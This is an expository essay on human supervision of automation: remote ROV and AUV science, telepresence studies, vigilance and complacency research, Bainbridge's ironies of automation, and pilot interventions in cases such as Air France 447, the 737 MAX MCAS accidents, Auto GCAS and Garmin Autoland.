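With a good satellite link, the scientists in the control room can be anywhere. Mirmalek and Raineault (2024), in *Remote science at sea with remotely operated vehicles*, trace how this developed. In 2005 Deborah Kelley and a team of 21 scientists and students spent nine days directing ROV dives on a field of hot springs in the Atlantic from a room at the University of Washington. Video, voice and data took about 1.5 seconds to arrive. That delay would have made steering difficult, but the pilots stayed on the ship, and a scientist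 who wants a closer look at a rock can easily wait that long.

SUBSEA, a later project funded by NASA and the US ocean agency NOAA, tested how much live conversation between ship and shore the work needs. In 2019 it sent an ROV to hot springs off Oregon. For the first 40% of the working time, the scientists on shore could watch the dives but not talk or type to the people running them. They sent written directions instead, with two written exchanges every 24 hours and a daily conference call. When the organisers lifted the restriction, the scientists mostly kept to their written plans, and the expedition met its objectives.

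The restriction removed only the scientists' conversation with the ship. They were together in one room in Rhode Island and could still talk to each other, so the result may be weaker evidence against Mindell than it seems. It suggests that a team can direct good science without speaking to the pilot, as Mars rover teams do every day. These scientists were also experienced, and had spent a cruise the year before working out what information they needed.

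Many scientists would still rather go to sea. A 2014 project planned to study how six early-career scientists worked from shore, but three of them joined the ship and one left after a few days. The remaining two were too few to draw conclusions about their working habits, but the expedition itself completed 19 of its 21 objectives. The SUBSEA organisers learned from this and barred the lead scientists from the ship.

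Because of the pandemic, scientists led dives mostly from shore on three expeditions off the US west coast in 2020. A rotating group of 30 led 26 dives, whereas an expedition would normally have three lead scientists. They collected 393 samples, and the lead scientists reported no loss of scientific objectives. Specialists who would not have had a place on the ship could lead a single dive, including one to the habitat of a commercially important flatfish. But people at home had to fit dives around childcare and other work while the ship's schedule kept changing. They also needed meetings or documents to make plans that people on a ship would settle over dinner.

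### What sound can carry

Jason's cable forces the ship to stay close above the vehicle and coordinate every move with it. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable and can range more freely, but radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so it has to communicate by sound.

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so a signal takes at least six seconds to reach a vehicle 4,500 metres away and return. Over several kilometres, an acoustic modem typically carries at most a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 80 seconds to send, and live video is impossible. Operators using such a link cannot feel present on the seafloor as Jason's pilots did.

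WHOI's Autonomous Benthic Explorer, or ABE, started work in the 1990s. Engineers programmed its route before the dive, and scientists saw most of the results after they recovered it. Its successor, Sentry, can send brief reports by sound during a dive and accept changes to its plan. MIT News' *Robots and us* reports Mindell's argument that submersibles are "more effective when they have even a little communication" with the people monitoring them.

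If an AUV's main sensor fails two hours into a twenty-hour survey and there is no link, the team finds out eighteen hours later and has to repeat nearly everything. A 200-bit status message, which takes two seconds to send even at 100 bits per second, would let the team know to bring the vehicle home. The six-second delay does no harm because nobody is steering. The first few bits are probably the most valuable, and extra capacity adds less until there is enough for live video and close work with an arm.

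However, a ship normally has to stay within acoustic range to hear the vehicle. An older WHOI estimate put the cost of running Alvin and its ship at about $45,000 a day, so freeing a ship to leave an AUV and do other work may be worth the occasional lost survey. Mindell's evidence is also a collection of historical cases without a controlled comparison. The claim is convincing for expeditions where the ship has to be nearby anyway, but much weaker for simple surveys by vehicles cheap enough to send out in numbers.

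WHOI's hybrid vehicles are better evidence for the value of a link, because their designers could have relied on full autonomy but still put considerable effort into letting people see and steer. Nereus could travel freely like an AUV or pay out a hair-thin optical fibre and send live video like an ROV. It carried its own batteries, so the fibre carried only data. In 2009 it reached the deepest part of the ocean, nearly 11 kilometres down, and in 2014 WHOI lost it at a depth of 9,900 metres. Nereid Under Ice uses a similar fibre to explore beneath sea ice, where a ship cannot follow overhead, and can find its own way back if the fibre breaks. In 2021 engineers tested running it with some operators on the ship and others at WHOI.

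The offshore energy industry has also moved pilots ashore. Companies including Oceaneering and IKM Subsea fly ROVs in the North Sea from control rooms in Norway. Some are "resident" vehicles, which stay on the seabed between jobs for weeks or months, with a dock or cage for shelter and power. Where a fibre-optic cable links the site to the coast, the fibre itself adds only about three milliseconds of delay for a pilot 300 kilometres away, and an inspection does not have to wait for a ship.

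### The same feeling on Mars

By Hodges's definition, nobody on Earth can have telepresence on Mars. Hodges and two colleagues would like astronauts to orbit Mars and operate robots on the surface with almost no delay, as Minsky suggested in 1980.

Yet studies of a Mars rover team describe something very like the mood in Jason's van. The computer scientist William Clancey and the sociologist Janet Vertesi each spent a long time observing the team behind Spirit and Opportunity at work and wrote an ethnography of it. Clancey's *Working on Mars* (2012) presents the scientists as the explorers, who project themselves into the rover's body to imagine what they could see or reach. Vertesi's *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) describes team members acting out the rover's movements with their own arms and bodies. Team members also spent hours processing the rover's pictures and discussing them until they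 agreed on what to do next.

Mars teams therefore talk, share pictures and imagine the site, but they have neither live video nor immediate control. This gives Mindell's account some independent support and suggests that the feeling of presence can persist despite a delay that makes real-time steering impossible, provided people have time to study the place between commands.

There is also a dispute about how much the delay matters for science. The Space Review's *Our Robots, Ourselves* recounts a complaint by Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Spirit and Opportunity, that a geologist on site could do in days what took the rovers years. Mindell replies that geology does not need quick reactions because rocks do not move. But rovers wear out and budgets end, so a team that works slowly will visit fewer rocks.

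### Does feeling present improve the work?

Stephen Ellis, a researcher at NASA, argued in *Presence of Mind* (1996) that an interface exists to give people the information and control they need, and that the feeling of being there is a side effect of secondary importance. Many designers have assumed instead that a stronger sense of presence will make an operator better at the job.

One of Ellis's examples is a tool for planning manoeuvres near a space station. If a spacecraft behind the station in the same orbit fires its engine to catch up, it moves forward at first. But the burn also lifts it into a higher orbit, where objects travel more slowly, so after several minutes it starts to fall further behind. A vivid view from the cockpit would encourage the wrong instinct, which is to thrust towards the station. Ellis and a colleague, Arthur Grunwald, built a display that works better because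 it shows the route from outside. The planner moves points along the route, and the computer works out the engine burns.

Underwater vehicles have a similar problem, since an ROV's front camera cannot show whether the tail is about to hit a rock. Medea's view from above helps Jason's crew with this. *EgoExo++* (2024) describes software that builds an outside view from an ROV's earlier pictures and draws the vehicle in it. The project's own ROV operators reported that outside views were more useful for manoeuvring safely. Fifteen people who watched recordings of its cave dives gave the display an average usability score of 77.5 out of 100. Neither result measures performance, but the operators' preference is what Ellis would expect.

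Other experiments measured what people lose when they are not physically there. In *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors*, Kumar, Mellinkoff and Bailey Martin (2020) asked 15 people to assemble three small radio antennas with a rover and its arm, as astronauts might on the Moon. Each person did the job twice, once in the room with the rover and once from another room through two cameras. Remote assembly took 27% longer. The two conditions did not differ significantly in the number of failures, such as dropped parts, or in scores on a questionnaire about situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.

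Kumar and colleagues had expected awareness to be worse in the remote condition, and concluded that the questionnaire was at fault. They may be right, since participants could read some of its questions in different ways and the sample was too small to detect modest differences in the scores. But people working through cameras may instead have understood the situation well and just needed longer to judge depth, and completion time alone cannot distinguish slow work from poor awareness.

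*PUPPET* (Vats, Groshev and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Thirty people used a wheeled robot with one arm to move a plastic cylinder from a table to a shelf. In both conditions, they controlled the arm with a keyboard and the base with a joystick. After a practice attempt, they averaged 72.1 seconds in the same room as the robot and 95.0 seconds from elsewhere, watching three camera views on a monitor. Working through the monitor took 32% longer, close to the figure from the antenna experiment.

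In the third condition, people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a computer model of the laboratory. Their average time fell to 68.7 seconds, statistically no different from the average for people in the room. But the headset users also had better controls, because the robot's hand followed theirs, while the people in the room had to use a keyboard. A fair test of presence would have given them hand tracking too. The virtual laboratory also depended on motion-capture cameras that tracked markers on the robot and the cylinder to within a millimetre, and the seafloor has no such markers.

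*Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) reports an even larger gain for very large robot arms. Tasks took an average of 25.2 seconds with a headset and 45.5 with a monitor. Operators also felt more strongly that the robot's body was their own, with average scores of 77% with the headset and 51% with the monitor. However, the headset, unlike the monitor, also let operators look around by moving their heads, which could easily account for both improvements.

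Ellis proposed a way to separate the effect of presence on performance from the effects of its causes. Suppose operators feel as present with a sharp picture and crude touch feedback as they do with a blurred picture and excellent touch feedback. If presence itself improves performance, they should do equally well with both. In symbols, presence is a function P(x₁, x₂) of picture quality x₁ and touch quality x₂, and performance should then change only when P does. If operators are faster with the sharp picture, the picture is helping them directly and presence adds nothing to the explanation.

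Comparisons between a whole headset system and a monitor cannot provide this test, because they change the view, the controls and the feeling of presence all at once. They do give good reasons to improve what operators can see and how naturally they can move the robot. For a designer with a limited budget, these improvements are a safer aim than presence, which may well follow from them anyway.

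## Monitoring automation and why attention fails

A better view helps only if the operator is looking at it. The supervisor of a reliable machine spends most of the time monitoring, which means watching for the machine to stop doing what it should. The supervisor of Brooks's SUPERMAN arm did this for a few minutes at a time, but an airline crew may spend ten hours monitoring equipment that almost always works. People are poor at this kind of watching even when they try hard.

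### How monitoring fails

The best-known failure is a lapse of vigilance, in which attention fades with time. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied it during the Second World War because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that, they got only slightly worse.

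A complacent person is alert but relies too much on the automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), using 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Each person steered and managed the fuel while an automatic system watched the gauges for malfunctions. The person was supposed to catch the malfunctions the system missed. For some people, the system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% throughout four 30-minute sessions. For the others, it switched between those values every ten minutes. A large gap between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose automation varied caught about four-fifths.

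Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the steering and fuel tasks so that participants only had to watch the gauges. Participants then caught the malfunctions very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Fatigue therefore cannot explain why participants with several tasks missed malfunctions. They had shifted their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected to the word "complacency". Someone who rarely checks a reliable gauge may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss occasional failures because nobody can watch everything at once. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often people should check and then show that they check less often. Calling someone complacent seems fair if they stop checking a system that misses nearly half of all malfunctions, but much less fair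 if they are a pilot whose autopilot has worked for thousands of hours.

The out-of-the-loop problem appears when a person has to take over from automation. They can notice a failure immediately and still respond slowly and badly, because they were only watching the task and have lost track of it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) traces this to complacency and fading vigilance. An earlier experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) pointed to another cause. People made navigation decisions for car journeys with a computer adviser that did anywhere from none to all of the work. When the adviser failed, people who had been leaving the decisions to it took longer to decide than those who had worked without it throughout. They knew the facts on the screen about as well as the others did, but understood less well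 what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was that people had gone from working out answers to reading them.

*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and Airbus tried to distinguish fading vigilance from disengagement, the state of someone who has had nothing to do for a while. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The altitude, speed, heading and flap readings drifted slightly all the time. Occasionally one changed by a larger amount for three seconds, and the volunteer had to judge whether it had moved in the same direction as the last large change. The gaps between these changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, with short gaps the most common, so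 that volunteers would not become more certain of a change the longer they waited.

People responded more slowly after long gaps between changes, even after accounting for how long they had been working. Ficarella and colleagues attribute this to disengagement. But the volunteers had to remember the direction of the previous change, and after a minute and a half some may have needed longer to recall it. The eye-tracking results avoid this problem because they come from the four seconds before each change. People looked around less both when they had been at the task for a long time and when they had been idle. Measures such as blinking and eyelid opening distinguished the two states.

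### Bainbridge's argument

In five pages about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that such failures follow from the way engineers divide the work. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest. Usually this means monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.
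2. To take over, a person needs practised hands, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. People acquire and keep these things by controlling the process themselves.
4. In normal conditions the automation controls the process.

Better automation therefore leaves the operator less prepared to replace it. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than a person who had been in control all day.

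Bainbridge used observations of process operators to argue that manual skills deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like the beginner, and will find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own corrections. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that the early automated plants were relying on monitors who had once been manual operators, because their successors would never have learned those skills.

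A company installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person, yet asks a person to monitor it. If the computer weighs too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Good automation can also hide a fault. For example, a controller that opens a valve a little further each hour to make up for a leak keeps the reading steady until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Tan and colleagues study a similar problem, "silent reliability degradation", in which automation becomes less accurate without any signal and the operator has to infer the decline from scattered errors.

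Bainbridge overstated some of her claims, including how badly attention fails. She cited Mackworth for the statement that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Yet Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals in their second hour. Missing more than a quarter of signals would be alarming in a nuclear plant, but the volunteers' attention had declined rather than collapsed.

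The argument also applies only where a person must take over quickly. Bainbridge wrote that if a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the automation should shut it down. A Mars rover can stop when something goes wrong and leave its supervisors hours to find out why, but an aircraft in flight can't. Bainbridge thought a human response was useless for failures that develop within seconds, and wanted a reliable automatic one, whatever it cost. If the designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

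The argument still holds even though designers can automate far more now than in 1983. The faults left for people to handle are rarer and stranger, like the shared brake wiring on Perseverance, so people get less practice with them.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether skill fades in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown 17,844 hours on average. The pilots spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into an airport most of them did not know, while the researchers took away different parts of the automation.

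The pilots had retained most of their manual flying skills. During the arrival, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They strayed from their course on 1 of 48 occasions, compared with none when the autopilot was flying. They also strayed from their assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often, but these differences were not statistically significant. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

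The pilots' thinking skills had declined more. In another test, they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route. All 16 had learned to do this in training, and none had kept it up. All but one could still tune a beacon, so they had not forgotten the equipment, but only one got through the whole exercise without a significant error. Pilots lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Four never set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

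Casner and colleagues then caused instruments to fail and secretly switched off the associated warnings. When they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, every pilot said that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 still followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The pilots were vigilant enough to notice the failure but had trouble making sense of it.

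About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

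Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight lose the ability to do the tasks the computer handles. But pilots with a weaker grasp of navigation may also drift because they find the flight harder to follow. Mind wandering does not have to come from trust in the automation, either. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) reports an experiment in which mind wandering during automated tasks did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

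The results only partly support Bainbridge's argument. Bainbridge expected hand control to deteriorate, particularly its fine timing, but it held up well in these pilots. The results fit the prediction about knowledge and awareness much better. Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in older cockpits, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They also warn that the finding about hand skills may not apply to pilots who learn less hand flying to begin with, which was Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators.

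### Helpful until it fails

Bainbridge's argument suggests that more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested this by dividing a control task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with these functions divided between person and computer in different ways, and the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

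David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley studied the question in 2000 using a simulated telerobot, a remote arm that handled nuclear material. With more automation, the human-machine team performed better and people reported less workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it reacted more slowly and performed worse. People recovered best when they had been working at lower and intermediate levels of automation, where they still carried out the movements themselves.

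Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher when the computer does more within a stage of the task or takes on later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder. The losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

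Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Let p be the chance of a failure on one mission, B the benefit of the extra automation when nothing fails, and L the extra loss when something does. The automation then pays on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

If failures occur on one mission in a thousand, the loss from a failure would have to be 999 times the benefit of a successful mission to cancel out the gains. That will never happen with a robot that sorts parcels, but it easily could with an airliner, if the benefit is a slightly easier flight and the loss is the aircraft. The formula slightly overstates the value of automation because p and L are connected. As failures become rarer, people get less practice at dealing with them, and each one may do more damage.

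### A test with real operators

Johnson (2025) still calls these trade-offs clear, but some researchers doubt that they exist outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported on professional operators working in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not produce the predicted combination of better routine performance and worse performance after a failure.

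Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. It had not measured routine performance, so it could not show one half of the trade-off. They also thought that it had used the wrong kind of automation and an unsuitable measure of situation awareness, and that it might have had too few operators to detect a difference. They added that the operators' own ratings had leaned in the predicted direction.

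These are serious objections, and a missing effect in one study would not normally outweigh 18 experiments. But Jamieson and Skraaning have a more general reason for doubting the 18, which they gave in a reply to David Kaber. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce how people will perform in a power plant from data on simple tasks. They would rather base design principles on studies of real work. Kaber had helped to study the levels but had by then become a critic of them, and complained that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, had answered him by defending the trade-off model and arguing that designers could simplify or extend it to meet some of the criticism.

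The dispute is over whether an experienced crew, with procedures, alarms and colleagues, behaves like a student alone at a screen. Experience seems to change how people monitor. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, and to help it once in each tunnel by marking a point for it to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same thing until they stepped in, and in each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own.

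This evidence is modest because the study had only five experienced users, and the analysis treated each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. All the participants were also waiting for the robot to get into trouble, so the experiment could not show whether experienced people stop watching when trouble is rare. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using beginners' behavior to predict what trained operators will do.

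Several experiments have found the trade-off when one person does an unfamiliar task with automation that fails without warning, so it is probably real in those conditions. Its size in a staffed control room is unknown. Long experience doesn't guarantee protection against it. Casner's pilots were as experienced as any operators in this research, and most of them still could not navigate without mistakes when they had no computer.

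### Remedies

Giving people the task back from time to time is a remedy with direct experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. They returned the gauges to manual monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and people caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Varying the automation's reliability, which the 1993 experiment might seem to recommend, is impractical because engineers would have to make the system worse on purpose. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed artificially often.

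Designers can also leave part of the task with the person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target and monitored a display by hand while a computer helped with targeting. With full automation, the computer found and identified the target and released the weapon. With partial automation, the pilot made the decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, even though they had more to do.

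But not every division of labour helps. When the person and computer in Endsley and Kaber's experiment generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. Similarly, when Casner's pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away with the flight director and automatic throttle on but the autopilot off, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. They missed only two when they flew without the flight director and set the thrust themselves. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves when the autopilot is off. A half-automated system can be harder to understand than a fully automated or fully manual one, so designers need to test the specific division they plan to use.

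Practice should go mainly to thinking skills, because those fade faster. Casner and colleagues say this does not require an expensive simulator, citing good evidence that computer-based ones can maintain such skills. The content of the practice matters more than the equipment. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for working one out.

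For rare events, the machine should do as much of the monitoring as possible and alert the operator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's results suggest that people with no other task can also monitor well, at least for half an hour at a time, but few employers will pay for that. Eye tracking might one day show when an operator's attention has lapsed. So far, Ficarella and colleagues can predict slow responses better than chance, but not nearly accurately enough for a cockpit alarm.

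The easiest remedy, telling people to monitor more actively, has the least support. Casner and colleagues doubted that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails. Plants used to make operators log readings by hand to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

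## Intervention: taking over from automation in aircraft and spacecraft

People monitor automation so that they can step in when it goes wrong. Intervention is a change of control during a task, in which one party overrides, corrects or replaces the other. In an airliner, it can be as small as correcting a target, as when a pilot sees a storm ahead and turns a knob to set a new heading for the autopilot to fly. A pilot can also change the autopilot's mode, which determines what it does with a given input, for example from following the stored route to holding a heading. Disconnecting the autopilot is a larger intervention, because someone then has to fly by hand. A crew can also abandon a landing and climb away, or abort a docking and back the spacecraft off.

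A pilot who sets a new autopilot heading to avoid a storm needs to know only where the storm is, but one who takes over from the automation needs to know the aircraft's speed, attitude and height, what has failed, and how the aircraft will respond to the controls after the failure. Some aircraft can now also take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

### The time condition

An intervention succeeds only if the person is quick enough:

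time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

The time available runs from the start of the problem to the last moment when the right action would still help. Suppose an autopilot begins an unwanted descent 1,000 feet above the ground, at 3,000 feet per minute, and levelling off will use up 300 feet. The aircraft loses 50 feet every second, so the crew have 14 seconds to act before it descends the other 700 feet. If they take four seconds to notice, five to understand, two to decide and one to act, they start levelling off with two seconds to spare. If understanding takes ten seconds instead of five, they need 17 seconds and hit the ground.

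Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem found that people who have only been watching are slow at the first two steps. The formula also makes intervention seem more orderly than it is, because people under pressure often act before they understand the situation, and the wrong action can shorten the time available.

### Air France 447

Both happened on 1 June 2009, when an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the trouble started, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The times below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

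| Time (UTC) | Seconds elapsed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
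| 2:11:37 | 92 | The other pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once, without saying so |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns at about this time. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The pilots noticed the disconnection immediately and acted within seconds, but they never understood the situation. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. BEA found that the crew did not connect the missing speed readings with the procedure for that failure, recognise that they were approaching a stall, or diagnose the stall once they were in it. All three pilots had practised a flight with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season.

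The crew probably had plenty of time at first. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the one in front of the pilot flying recovered about a minute after the disconnection. If the crew had held the nose and engine power roughly steady, the correct speeds would probably have returned before anything dangerous happened. Even at 2:10:49, the angle of attack was slightly under five degrees and the aircraft was still flying. The pilot flying then kept raising the nose after the stall warning sounded, and within a minute the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

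By then the stall warning was making matters worse. After sounding for 54 seconds, it stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was still in a deep stall. About half a minute later the pilot flying lowered the nose. This was correct, but it made the speeds valid again, which set off the warning. A pilot trying to work out which action helped would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

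The second pilot, who was not flying, helped somewhat. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying lowered the nose a little in response. But the A330's control sticks move independently, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing, and near the end both were moving their sticks at once.

### The 737 MAX accidents

On Air France 447 the automation disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft, but in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents it kept moving the aircraft's controls after the pilots had intervened. Boeing had added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to adjust how the MAX handled at high angles of attack. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack.

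On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain brought it back up with a switch on the control column, which interrupted MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. The crew countered it more than twenty times, repeatedly meeting the time condition, but each correction gave them only a few more seconds. The captain then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

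The pilots needed to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, using two switches between the seats. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the evening before, reportedly at the suggestion of an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit, and had flown on to Jakarta. That crew did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to diagnose a system they did not know existed.

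By March 2019, pilots had heard about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 diagnosed the problem correctly and used the cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that the crew could not wind the stabiliser back by hand against the force of the air. They apparently restored the electric power to get help from the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

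Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. At roughly 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time and its full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the assumption was too optimistic partly because Boeing's tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude. A real crew had to sort through these before they could understand what the stabiliser was doing.

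The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. These changes mostly give pilots more time to respond. Boeing also trained crews to understand the system sooner, but relying on a design that tolerates a slow response is much safer than relying on that training.

### When the machine overrides the pilot

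In a hard turn, blood drains from a fighter pilot's head, and the pilot can lose consciousness for many seconds while the aircraft dives at hundreds of metres per second. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a spoken warning, so in 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the recovery itself.

Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this escape path with a digital map of the terrain. As long as the path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does not intervene, however steep the dive. When the path is about to enter that margin, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override the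 system or switch it off.

Pilots are willing to fly with Auto GCAS because it triggers late. An F-16 pilot dives at the ground on purpose in training and in combat, and would soon disable a system that interfered. The designers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Auto GCAS waits until the last safe moment, when nearly any conscious pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so.

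In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than eight times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a steep dive under full power while the instructor, in another F-16, shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. Few safety systems have such direct evidence that they work, since in cases like this one the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. The system protects only against terrain on its map and does not prevent collisions with other aircraft.

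Auto GCAS and MCAS both move the controls without the pilot's approval. But one false reading could make MCAS act early and repeatedly in an aircraft that was in no danger, and the pilots had not learned how to stop it. An automatic override is easiest to justify when it acts rarely and on good evidence, and a capable pilot can cancel it.

Garmin's Autoland replaces the pilot for the rest of the flight. The US company developed it for small aircraft that often have only one pilot, and the FAA first approved it in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, announces the plan by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

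Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. According to the operator, they could have taken over but decided to leave it on because of the mountains, icing, cloud and unexplained loss of pressure. Autoland announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious, and then landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

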